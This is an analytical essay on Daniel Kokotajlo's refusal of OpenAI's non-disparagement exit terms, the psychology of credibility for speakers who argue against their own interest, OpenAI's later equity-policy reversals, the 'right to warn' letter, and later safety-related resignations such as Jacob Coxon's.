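Platformer, a technology newsletter, found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the open letter he helped to organise in June 2024 and the New York Times report that came with it. The complaint was about Microsoft's tests of Bing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer objected that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general worries to the products and decisions of the companies they worked for, and have surprisingly little to say about what safe development would look like. It also found the whole safety argument a bit tedious, because the harms from language models over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying", a judgement about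 2023 and early 2024 that is now out of date.

The newsletter itself offered the obvious defence, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This is reasonable, but an employee who saw something frightening and one who saw nothing unusual would both be vague if they had to keep the company's information private. The lack of detail in the allegations is therefore weak evidence either way.

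Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, though. On the same day as the letter, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on the route from GPT-4 to superintelligence and its dangers. He had presumably signed a confidentiality agreement too. Platformer thought his hypotheses couldn't be tested yet, but preferred the paper to the letter because it gave a more complete view of the problem. So a former employee could be detailed without revealing secrets if he was willing to argue at length from public information. Kokotajlo did something similar with *AI 2027*, but not until the following April.

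Some of his admirers had noticed the lack of detail earlier. On LessWrong, one reader told him they appreciated that he was not speaking loudly if he didn't yet have anything loud to say. Another asked what "hypothetical" concerns might cause somebody in his position to quit. One reader suggested a change to OpenAI's charter that would let it work with the military, but someone else replied that the charter had not changed. Someone also offered a theory about the board, Microsoft and the defence industry, but called it wild speculation. People seem to guess like this when someone makes a dramatic sacrifice without giving a reason, and their guesses can easily be more lurid than the truth.

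In the first weeks, the public learned little that the non-disparagement clause had kept secret, apart from the existence of the clause itself. Kokotajlo had not claimed there was more, however, and in August he told Fortune that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, a specific and unflattering claim that he could hardly have made safely under the clause. Whether such statements were worth $1.7 million is a question about what the refusal achieved, and he could have been sincere even if they were not.

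Platformer never mentioned the $1.7 million, although it quoted from the New York Times story that reported the figure. It did bring up employees' equity, but as a reason the vast majority of them had threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman returned as chief executive. Despite its complaints, it supported the signatories' main demand because it thought people who fear what is coming should be able to talk about it openly.

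It predicted that the letter would be a "Rorschach test", with readers seeing in it what they already thought about AI safety. Believers would welcome it as evidence that some insiders took the risks seriously, while sceptics would see another dire warning with no compelling evidence. The sceptic who admired Kokotajlo fits this only in part, because they remained unconvinced about AI takeover but admired him regardless.

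### Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem since the 1960s. In an experiment that Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published in 1966, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to an account in Rozenberg Quarterly. People don't expect a criminal to want stronger law enforcement, and they can't attribute his argument to self-interest, so they are more inclined to think that he means it or that the facts leave him no choice.

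Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested the parts of this explanation separately. Their participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly, and risk financial trouble, or gradually, and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had been affiliated with industry, and others with environmental groups. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

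*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes two suspicions about a lawyer's speech. A lawyer with an environmental background might honestly see only one side of the issue (knowledge bias), while a lawyer speaking to environmentalists might be telling them what they wanted to hear (reporting bias). When the speech matched the lawyer's background, participants judged him sincere but thought his view of the facts was slanted, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer whose background pointed the other way. When it matched the audience's wishes, they judged him insincere as well, and he was also unpersuasive.

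This is close to the difference between sincerity and accuracy. Money from OpenAI gave Kokotajlo a reason to misreport, so his willingness to lose it should have made readers less suspicious that he was saying what suited him. But it was not evidence against a knowledge bias. He had joined OpenAI already hoping that it would put much more into safety, and many of the people he knew worried about AI. A reader who thinks that this circle exaggerates the danger can accept that he risked nearly everything his family owned and still consider his judgement slanted.

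Kokotajlo also differs from the criminal and the industry lawyer in these experiments, who surprised people by what they said. He surprised people by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI, before he had said much about the company. Once he had resigned and refused, anyone would have expected him to criticise it. Participants in the experiments could weigh the speaker's interest against the message straight away, whereas people who read about the equity on LessWrong in May had to wait until June for his charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI.

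He came closer to arguing against his own interest after he knew he would keep his units, because a former employee who calls OpenAI reckless could reduce the value of his own stake. But this applies only to some of what he said, since a forecast that AGI may arrive by 2027 is, if anything, good for the share price of a company trying to build it.

The effect is not completely reliable even in the laboratory. Wood lists studies in which people found speakers who defied expectations more honest, expert or persuasive, but notes that others did not get the predicted results. In one of the exceptions, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Few of the studies had measured what people expected.

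Wood also suspected that the effect has a limit. If a speaker's position is very far from the listener's own, the listener may doubt that the facts could lead anyone there, and look for a bias whatever the speaker's interests are. To test this, she gave 288 students an interview in which a man called Jim disagreed with them, either moderately or strongly, about restricting pornography on campus. An earlier interview had shown some of them that he was strongly for or against free speech, which made his view on pornography either predictable or surprising. She predicted that surprise would make him more persuasive when his position was moderate and make no difference when it was extreme. If her reasoning is right, readers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might not be moved by someone who puts it at 70%, whatever that person sacrificed.

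### Whistleblowers, motives and money

More recent experiments deal with whistleblowers, whose situation is closer to Kokotajlo's than that of criminals or mayoral candidates. Psychologists in Munich and Amsterdam asked 201 people why an employee of an insurance company had kept quiet about colleagues misleading customers, or had reported them to the compliance department, a regulator or a newspaper. Most answers fell into four groups: a wish to help others, a wish to do harm, self-interest, and a sense that it was the right thing to do. In two further experiments with 867 people in total, participants' opinion of the employee's moral character was related to how much they attributed the employee's choice to a wish to help, a wish to do harm or a sense of duty, but not to how much they attributed it to self-interest.

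Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $1.7 million is good evidence against greed, but a person who hated his former employer might also give up a lot of money for the freedom to attack it. Readers who suspected a grudge had no reason to drop the suspicion when they heard about the equity. His behavior afterward is better evidence against a grudge. He didn't yet know what he wanted to say and was nervous of the press, which is not how people with a grudge usually behave.

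Researchers studying money and whistleblowing have mostly looked at rewards. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's *Motivating Whistleblowers* found that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report wrongdoing and did not substantially crowd out their other motives. In another set of experiments, on corporate reporting schemes, participants cooperated less with a co-worker they knew to be a whistleblower, and less still if that person had received a reward. Neither study tested whether losing money would raise a whistleblower's standing as much as receiving a reward lowers it.

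There is also some reason not to infer general virtue from a decision to speak up. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025), in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, measured the personalities of 724 people and a week later asked them to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that discharged patients too early. People who scored higher in honesty and humility were not significantly more likely to say they would report it, and six personality traits together explained about 3% of the variation in that choice. People who thought the hospital's conduct more wrong were more likely to say they would report it, though the correlation was modest (0.20). The decisions were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants, who were also choosing whether to disclose something, whereas Kokotajlo was choosing whether to stay free to do so. Still, the result fits the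 view that a refusal is better evidence of someone's opinion of the company than of their character.

### How to test the disclosure directly

No published study appears to have tested whether hearing about the equity Kokotajlo risked changes what the public thinks of his warning. Mowshowitz reproduced a survey about OpenAI from that May, but thought its results overstated the effect of the news because people answered one question right after reading unflattering facts about the company. A survey that gives everyone the same facts also can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

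The closest evidence on AI warnings comes from questionnaires given at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and the study did not compare the talk with one by a different speaker or examine what the speakers had sacrificed. Still, the results suggest that LessWrong readers are the wrong people to ask, because if a detail about the messenger changes anyone's mind,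 it will probably be someone new to the subject.

A direct test would be to give randomly chosen members of the public a short article containing a former researcher's warning, and vary only the description of the researcher's equity.

| Version | What the article adds to the warning |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing about equity |
| B | He refused to promise not to criticise the company, and risked equity worth 85% of his family's wealth |
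| C | The same as B, and the company later withdrew the threat, so he kept the equity |
| D | The company threatened other departing staff in this way, but he had no equity to lose |

Comparing versions A and B would show whether the sacrifice matters to readers. But B also contains bad news about OpenAI, and people might take the warning more seriously because they now think worse of the company. Version D tests for this. If it worked as well as B, readers would be responding to the threat rather than to the speaker's courage.

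The comparison between B and C is the most interesting here, because many people learned of the equity from stories that left out the ending. Under the signalling model, he should seem about as sincere in C as in B, because he took the same risk. If sincerity ratings fell sharply in C, readers of B had been responding to the loss they imagined. The experimenters should also ask what people think happened to the money, since many readers of B would probably assume it was gone.

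Participants would have to rate his sincerity and the accuracy of his warning separately, because a single question about whether they "trust" him would blur this distinction, which matters most. They would also have to estimate the risk themselves before and after reading. I have little confidence in my guess at the outcome, but Eagly and her colleagues' results suggest that ratings of his sincerity would clearly rise, while ratings of his accuracy would rise less or not at all.

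By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm), each version of the test would need about 16/*d*² participants, where *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations. If people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 400 people per version (*d* = 0.2). The difference between B and C is likely to be smaller. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about 1,600 people for each of those two versions, for a total of around 4,000.

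With that many participants, the experimenters could also check Platformer's prediction by comparing people who began with high estimates of the risk with those who began with low ones. They could give half the readers of B the dollar figure instead of the share of his wealth, to see whether people find $1.7 million more impressive than 85%.

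## What OpenAI changed after the agreements became public

OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity in stages between 17 May and late June 2024. It began on the day Piper's first article appeared, when a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so "if people do not sign a release or nondisparagement agreement when they exit".

This protected people who refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo, but did not help the much larger number who had signed and were still bound by the non-disparagement clause.

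### Altman's apology

Altman apologised on Twitter the next day. He repeated the promise, added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and said the company was already changing its exit papers. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI exodus* that the only remedy so far for people who had signed was an offer to contact Altman privately. Such a former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI would first have had to ask its chief executive for relief from the agreement.

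Altman also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published the documents, including the 2023 operating agreement with his signatures. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into that agreement without his knowledge, but OpenAI did not directly answer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

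The signatures are weaker evidence of what Altman knew than of what Kwon knew. Chief executives often sign long agreements drafted by lawyers without reading every clause, and Altman's denial was about the exit papers, which other executives had signed. Kwon's name was on the exit letter, which stated the 60-day rule in one plain sentence. In his message to staff, Kwon wrote that the team "did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for the delay. By the company's own account, then, someone there knew about the problem by around 20 April, yet OpenAI was still giving departing employees the old terms on 29 April.

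Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He may have drawn his conclusion from the same signatures everyone else had seen. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation.

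It is unproven whether Altman knew, but Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed documents that make it much harder to believe nobody in the leadership did.

### The memo of 23 May

On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

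OpenAI wrote to former employees on Thursday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the letter's central promise, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed the agreement. The company also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause or the non-solicitation terms, which restrict former staff from luring people away. This was the first real help for people who had signed, but critics soon found three gaps in it.

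OpenAI kept non-disparagement clauses in force where they were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The standard release contained no such promise, so this exception covered only people who had negotiated their own terms. In comments reproduced on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Piper said that Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, was one of them and that Anthropic's leaders probably were too. A company that agrees not to disparage someone can reasonably want the same in return, but the exception meant that outsiders still could not learn much from Sutskever's silence. Few people were better placed to judge the company, since he had helped to remove Altman in November 2023 and had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI.

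The memo might also not have bound OpenAI. William Saunders, another former employee, quoted the company as saying it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention it could later change. Beth Barnes, head of research at the AI testing organisation METR, had received an informal email releasing her from the two provisions but not from the whole agreement. She pointed out in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties.

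Former employees could probably rely on the promise more than its wording suggested. Courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have reasonably relied on, even without a new contract, and OpenAI had made this one in writing to hundreds of people and repeated it to the press. Barnes also thought it would be totally against OpenAI's interests to sue someone over reasonable criticism about safety.

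The third and more serious gap was that OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's units but still decided who could sell them. In late May a former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude anyone from tender offers or force former staff to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on his emails on 11 June. Another employee, who had just resigned, wrote on the company's Slack that after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken". He asked Altman how he expected people to trust him with AGI when he had failed at something much more basic, not threatening departing staff.

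### The June rules on selling equity

CNBC also reported that former employees who had left for competitors could not take part in OpenAI's tender offers, and had to sell through separate transactions with OpenAI or buyers it had approved. OpenAI explained that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, and that in earlier rounds it had disclosed detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to exclude a rival's employees, but legal experts told CNBC that treating them differently could be a problem, especially in California, where the law strongly protects people who change employers.

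About a week later, OpenAI posted new rules in the software its staff use to manage their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* describes them, and the table compares them with the old ones.

| | Before June 2024 | June 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on sales | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff, in at least two offers | The same limit for both |
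| Former staff at competitors | Excluded from official tender offers | Included with other former staff |
| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at the company's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it, and will revise its documents |
| Too few buyers | Former staff usually sold months after current staff | Current staff have priority |
| Donating equity to charity | Rounds for current staff, with no guarantee for former staff | Not addressed |

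The rules resolved the ex-employee's question about forced sales but only partly resolved his question about exclusion, because applying the same limits to all sellers does not guarantee that everyone will be allowed to sell. The promise to revise the documents was worth more than another public assurance.

In a letter of 22 July published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI to give up any other provisions it could use to penalise critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, but this did not answer the senators' question about other provisions. NDTV (2024) reported that he also kept the exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements.

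The sale to SoftBank that December was better evidence of change than any of these assurances. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that former staff could sell up to $10 million each. OpenAI guaranteed them at least $2 million, which had previously been their maximum. Goldman also noted that three of Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI in 2021, seemed to qualify.

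However, current employees could each sell the full $10 million, and their priority could have greatly reduced how much former employees could sell. Eligible stock was worth $2 billion, but SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, former employees would have absorbed the whole $400 million shortfall. If they held, say, $800 million of the eligible stock, they could have sold only half of it.

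The guarantee would have covered most of a stake like Kokotajlo's, to the extent that the units were old enough to qualify. Goldman did not report that OpenAI had excluded anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

### Who confirmed that they were free

Andrew Carr, who had left OpenAI in 2021, posted the whole memo on Twitter with the comment "I guess that settles that", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five public confirmations of release and inferred that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone.

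Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. Around half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the memo all later told her they had been released, and she could find no reason OpenAI would have released them but not most others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, apart from people with mutual non-disparagement clauses. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

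If OpenAI had released only half of the signers, chosen at random, the chance that all six people in her sample had been released would have been 1 in 64. If it had released 90%, the chance would have been about 53%. So OpenAI probably didn't leave out a large share of the signers, but it could have left out a few.

The secrecy clause still seemed to cover the agreement itself, so Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, asked OpenAI for permission before announcing his release. Another possible reason for the silence is that other former employees didn't bother to ask.

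Some former staff used their freedom to criticize OpenAI publicly. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. Under the old terms, anyone in the group who had signed the release would have risked their units. Markov still had much of his savings in OpenAI equity, but he evidently felt able to call Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration included in the same filing.

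### The "right to warn" letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others asked for more than OpenAI had offered in the May memo. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the letter they published on 4 June 2024, called on all advanced AI companies to accept four principles. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name. He said he had nothing to warn about but wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

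The first principle was that companies should not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". This is broader than OpenAI's promise not to cancel units, because barring a critic from a tender offer would plainly hinder the benefit without cancelling any units. OpenAI's June rules came two weeks later.

The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and a culture in which staff could criticise their company openly as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth principle, the contentious one, would bar companies from retaliating against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

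Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called this "obviously crazy". He argued that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they thought necessary. He predicted that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. In his view, people worried about AGI had always been free to say so in public as long as they kept confidential information private, and the letter threatened that arrangement. He would have accepted a narrower demand for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

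Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought Askell's views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing this might delay the launches, because they trusted Askell to be reasonable. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, argued that the public cannot check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, and that an employee who discovers a broken commitment may have nobody to tell except the company. Hilton added that under OpenAI's joining agreements, people could once lose their vested equity if the company fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. Hilton credited OpenAI with retracting that clause.

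"Carte blanche" exaggerates what the signatories asked for. They accepted that people should avoid disclosing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate internal process. But they wanted staff to be free to go public until such a process existed, which would have given employees a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, also thought the fourth principle went too far, though he considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm.

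OpenAI had also imposed more than Achiam's one condition. Staff could talk about catastrophe in general, but the exit papers barred people who left from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. Achiam's narrower condition would have left them with close to the freedom that Kokotajlo had risked his equity to keep.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law. Companies may not obstruct people who want to report possible violations of that law to the SEC. The whistleblowers' law firm alleged four violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

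- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep agreements secret even if the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- They had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The last allegation fits the general release that Vox published, in which departing employees gave up any money that might come from a government investigation. The first two fit it less well, because the release let people report OpenAI to federal agencies. Those two allegations may be about other contracts, since the complaint also covered the agreements employees signed when they joined.

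The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not usually say whether it is investigating a company, and no penalty or settlement seems to have become public.

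A fine might have deterred other companies, but it would have done little to address concerns like Kokotajlo's, because the SEC deals with securities violations and a company can race recklessly towards AGI without misleading investors.

Members of Congress also took up the complaint. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for the number of times employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democrats, asked which document would prevail if someone's contract conflicted with the employee handbook, which now allowed reports to any government agency. They also summarised Kwon's July letter, in which OpenAI said it had contacted staff again that month and updated the relevant documents. Kwon also mentioned an anonymous hotline, but OpenAI had set that up in March 2024, before the exit papers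 became public.

These letters requested information, and it is hard to trace any law to them. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) appears under a banner urging Congress to pass an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is evidence of a campaign for a bill rather than of a law that responds to this case.

Not every later change to OpenAI's equity was related to the affair. In December 2025 the company told staff that new employees would no longer have to wait six months for their first equity to vest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). This removed the kind of waiting period that Leopold Aschenbrenner had nearly completed when OpenAI fired him. But Fidji Simo, the company's applications chief, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks.

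### What caused the reversal

OpenAI says it had found the problem and begun to fix it before anyone reported on it. The date Kwon gave for the discovery is close to Kokotajlo's refusal, so a refusal may have led someone to reread the papers. But Kwon did not say what prompted the discovery, and the papers of 29 April still contained the old terms. Kokotajlo said OpenAI "only course-corrected under public pressure", and the order of events supports him.

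| New pressure | What OpenAI then conceded |
|---|---|
| Piper's first article, with Kokotajlo's case (17 May) | It would not cancel the units of people who refused to sign |
| The leaked documents and questions from staff (22 May) | It released most people who had signed |
| CNBC's report on tender offers and complaints from current and former staff (11 June) | It equalised sale limits and gave up forced sales |

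Kokotajlo's refusal contributed most to the first concession, because it let Piper name someone who had faced the threat and was free to talk about it. His lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, said Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity led to many of the later revelations. But Piper had also seen the agreement, and without it OpenAI could have dismissed the story as one former employee's misunderstanding.

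The first concession would have been enough to protect Kokotajlo's units. OpenAI released everyone else only after Vox had shown it the documents with its executives' signatures, which made it very hard to treat the threat as a stray provision in old paperwork. The refusal and the leak are partly connected, because the material Vox published included some of Kokotajlo's own papers and emails, along with papers supplied by other people.

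Staff anger is harder to measure than public embarrassment, but it probably mattered at least as much. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company after the first article. Most employees held the same kind of equity, and all of them would leave eventually, so the threat applied to them too. A company that competes for researchers can tolerate a week of bad press more easily than it can tolerate employees who doubt that their pay is theirs. The June rules also suggest that staff anger mattered, since they dealt with limits and forced sales that greatly worried shareholders but hardly concerned the general public.

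The amount Kokotajlo had risked probably made little difference, since the dollar figure became public twelve days after OpenAI had sent its memo.

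## Departures after vested equity was made safe

Once OpenAI had promised to leave vested units alone, people who left could criticise it and lose little or nothing. That was good for them and for anyone who wanted to hear from them, but it made their criticism a weaker signal of how strongly they felt. Kokotajlo's refusal showed that he valued his freedom to speak enough to put most of his family's savings at risk. Someone who left in 2025 and called OpenAI reckless may have felt just as strongly, but the criticism alone no longer proved that.

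The earlier invented example of 1,000 departing employees, 200 of them seriously alarmed, roughly illustrates the change. If everyone who signs keeps quiet, only about five people criticise the company, and an outsider can be about 98% sure that any given critic is seriously alarmed. If everyone is free to speak, 116 people criticise it, including 16 with lesser grievances, and the outsider can be only 86% sure. Silence becomes more informative, because the chance that a silent person is seriously alarmed is about 11%, compared with almost 20% when signers keep quiet.

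Outsiders benefit from critics' vested equity being safe. Each critic is slightly less convincing, but there are over a hundred of them, and outsiders can compare their accounts. This helps show whether the warnings are accurate, which risking equity could hardly do.

The gain is much smaller if alarmed people are reluctant to speak for other reasons, such as awkwardness with former colleagues. If only one in ten of them spoke up, there would be 20 alarmed critics and 16 others, so an outsider could be only 56% sure that any one critic was alarmed.

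A critic who gives specific reasons depends less on a costly signal to be believed. Miles Brundage, who had worked on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and published some of his reasons on Substack. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that his colleague Rosie Campbell later left too, citing his departure and "the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team". Reporters can check whether OpenAI dissolved the team, so readers don't need to know what Campbell risked by mentioning it.

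### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than Kokotajlo's had. Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, announced on X that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post soon had more than 115 million views.

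Coxon then told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested. He had worked there for four months, and equity began vesting after six. Axios wrote in its headline that he "gave up his equity" and reported further down that he still had equity in OpenAI.

The phrase "gave up" means quite different things for Coxon, Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired just before his first equity vested.

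| | Earned equity put at risk | Future equity passed up | Equity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About $1.7 million | The unvested part of his OpenAI grant | The $1.7 million, after OpenAI withdrew the threat |
| Aschenbrenner | None | Close to $1 million, which OpenAI offered for his signature | None known |
| Coxon | None reported | His Anthropic grant, value not published | His OpenAI equity, value not published |

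The Axios headline is right that Coxon left without the Anthropic equity. Kokotajlo, by contrast, ended up with his units. But the headline's phrase "his equity" suggests that Coxon already owned it. He had not earned any of it by the usual rules of start-up pay, and nobody had threatened to take anything away.

Coxon may still have given up a lot. When a company imposes a waiting period, employees usually receive equity for the whole period on the day it ends. If Anthropic does this, he would have received six months' worth by staying two more months. At $1.5 million a year, the average at OpenAI in 2025, that would be $750,000, including $500,000 for the four months he had already worked. His actual grant may have been much larger or smaller.

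No report suggests that Anthropic made the equity conditional on silence, so he could apparently have stayed until November, collected the first instalment and published the same post. His decision to give up that money and leave two months earlier suggests that he thought the warning was urgent, or that he could not stand to keep doing the work. Kokotajlo was risking his units, as far as he knew in April 2024, for the right to criticise OpenAI at all.

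Leaving early is also harder to interpret than refusing exit papers, because people who quit after four months over a manager they dislike or for a better offer give up the same equity. Coxon's public explanation makes those motives less likely in his case, but the lost equity alone can't rule them out. He also told Axios that he was worried about what Anthropic would do under pressure but had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which an employee with a grudge would probably not have volunteered.

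Coxon himself told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," which is a claim to be disinterested rather than to have made a sacrifice. NDTV, citing Axios, reported that he was unwilling to add to Anthropic's value once he had lost faith in its work, which sounds more like a motive. NDTV added that most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe, but Axios had written only that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had "presumably" done so after their stock vested.

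### Keeping shares in a company one criticises

Coxon still stood to gain from a rise in OpenAI's valuation, but no longer from a rise in Anthropic's.

One can see the stake as a conflict of interest, since someone who owns part of OpenAI gets richer if it does well and may therefore go easy on it, or favour rules that hurt its rivals more than OpenAI. One can also see it as a lasting reason to keep quiet, in which case a critic who speaks anyway is more believable than one with nothing to lose.

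Shareholders want the share price to go up, which is a reason to discount their praise and be wary of their silence. It is also a reason to give more weight to any criticism from them that would lower the price if people believed it.

That condition is hard to check for warnings about AI. Saying that OpenAI cuts corners on safety is bad for its shares, but investors who are told that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone may mainly conclude that the product works. Coxon seems to have anticipated this, because he insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". His post criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas an attack on Anthropic alone might have helped his OpenAI shares. A suspicious reader could still see a bias towards OpenAI in his remark to Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", though he said the same about China.

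The sums involved also weaken both views. Suppose a former employee holds $10 million of OpenAI stock and publishes a criticism that takes 0.1% off the company's value. At the $830 billion valuation that Fore reported in February 2026, shareholders would lose $830 million in total, and the critic would lose $10,000. A one in ten chance of forfeiting the stock would cost the critic $1 million on average. A criticism would have to wipe out a tenth of the company's value, or $83 billion, to cost the critic as much, and hardly any blog post does that. So holding shares is a much weaker restraint than the old exit papers were, and a critic who speaks out despite it sends only a weak signal.

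The same arithmetic suggests that few holders would lie to protect the share price. Wishful thinking seems more likely, since a person whose savings depend on OpenAI has a reason to hope that the company is well run. Critics have evidently resisted this bias, at least in part. It is more of a worry with former employees who looked at the same facts and concluded that everything was fine.

Andrew Ho, the former researcher who told Fortune he was trying not to think about his locked-up OpenAI equity, is an unusually clear example of someone publicly questioning the value of his own shares. According to Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, he left in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares he could not sell. The next morning he wrote that the leading AI companies were overvalued, that OpenAI's valuation could plausibly fall by 50%, and that colleagues eligible for tender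 offers should sell. A 50% fall would have cost him about $350,000.

Being unable to sell made Ho more credible, because a shareholder who can sell may do so first and then criticise the company without risking money on the shares. But he had just founded a company to sell training data to the same AI companies, and he argued in part that they had used up the easy gains and would need the kind of data he planned to sell. His complaint was also about money rather than safety.

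After OpenAI released them from the non-disparagement terms, many former employees were in a similar position, free to criticise the company while still holding its units. Kokotajlo's complaints about OpenAI's safety reviews ran slightly against his financial interest, but his forecast of AGI by 2027 did not. Todor Markov's court declaration against Altman is better evidence of conviction than most criticism from shareholders. It supported Elon Musk's lawsuit, which threatened the company's structure and could have changed the value of Markov's equity by far more than 0.1%. But Markov was working for Anthropic by then, so he had conflicting interests.

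The units are another possible reason why some people who leave say nothing. Suppose some alarmed people keep quiet because of their units, so that 30% of alarmed people speak out instead of 50%. In the invented example, the chance that a silent person is alarmed would then be about 15%, roughly midway between the figures with and without the gag.

Selling their equity would remove the conflict of interest, but former employees often can't sell. Selling would also leave them with less money at risk if they criticized the company later. Critics would probably help readers more by stating what equity they hold and whether they have had a chance to sell it.

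### Confidentiality and the firings of October 2026

The release did not affect the confidentiality agreements that employees sign when they join, and events in 2026 suggest that OpenAI takes them seriously.

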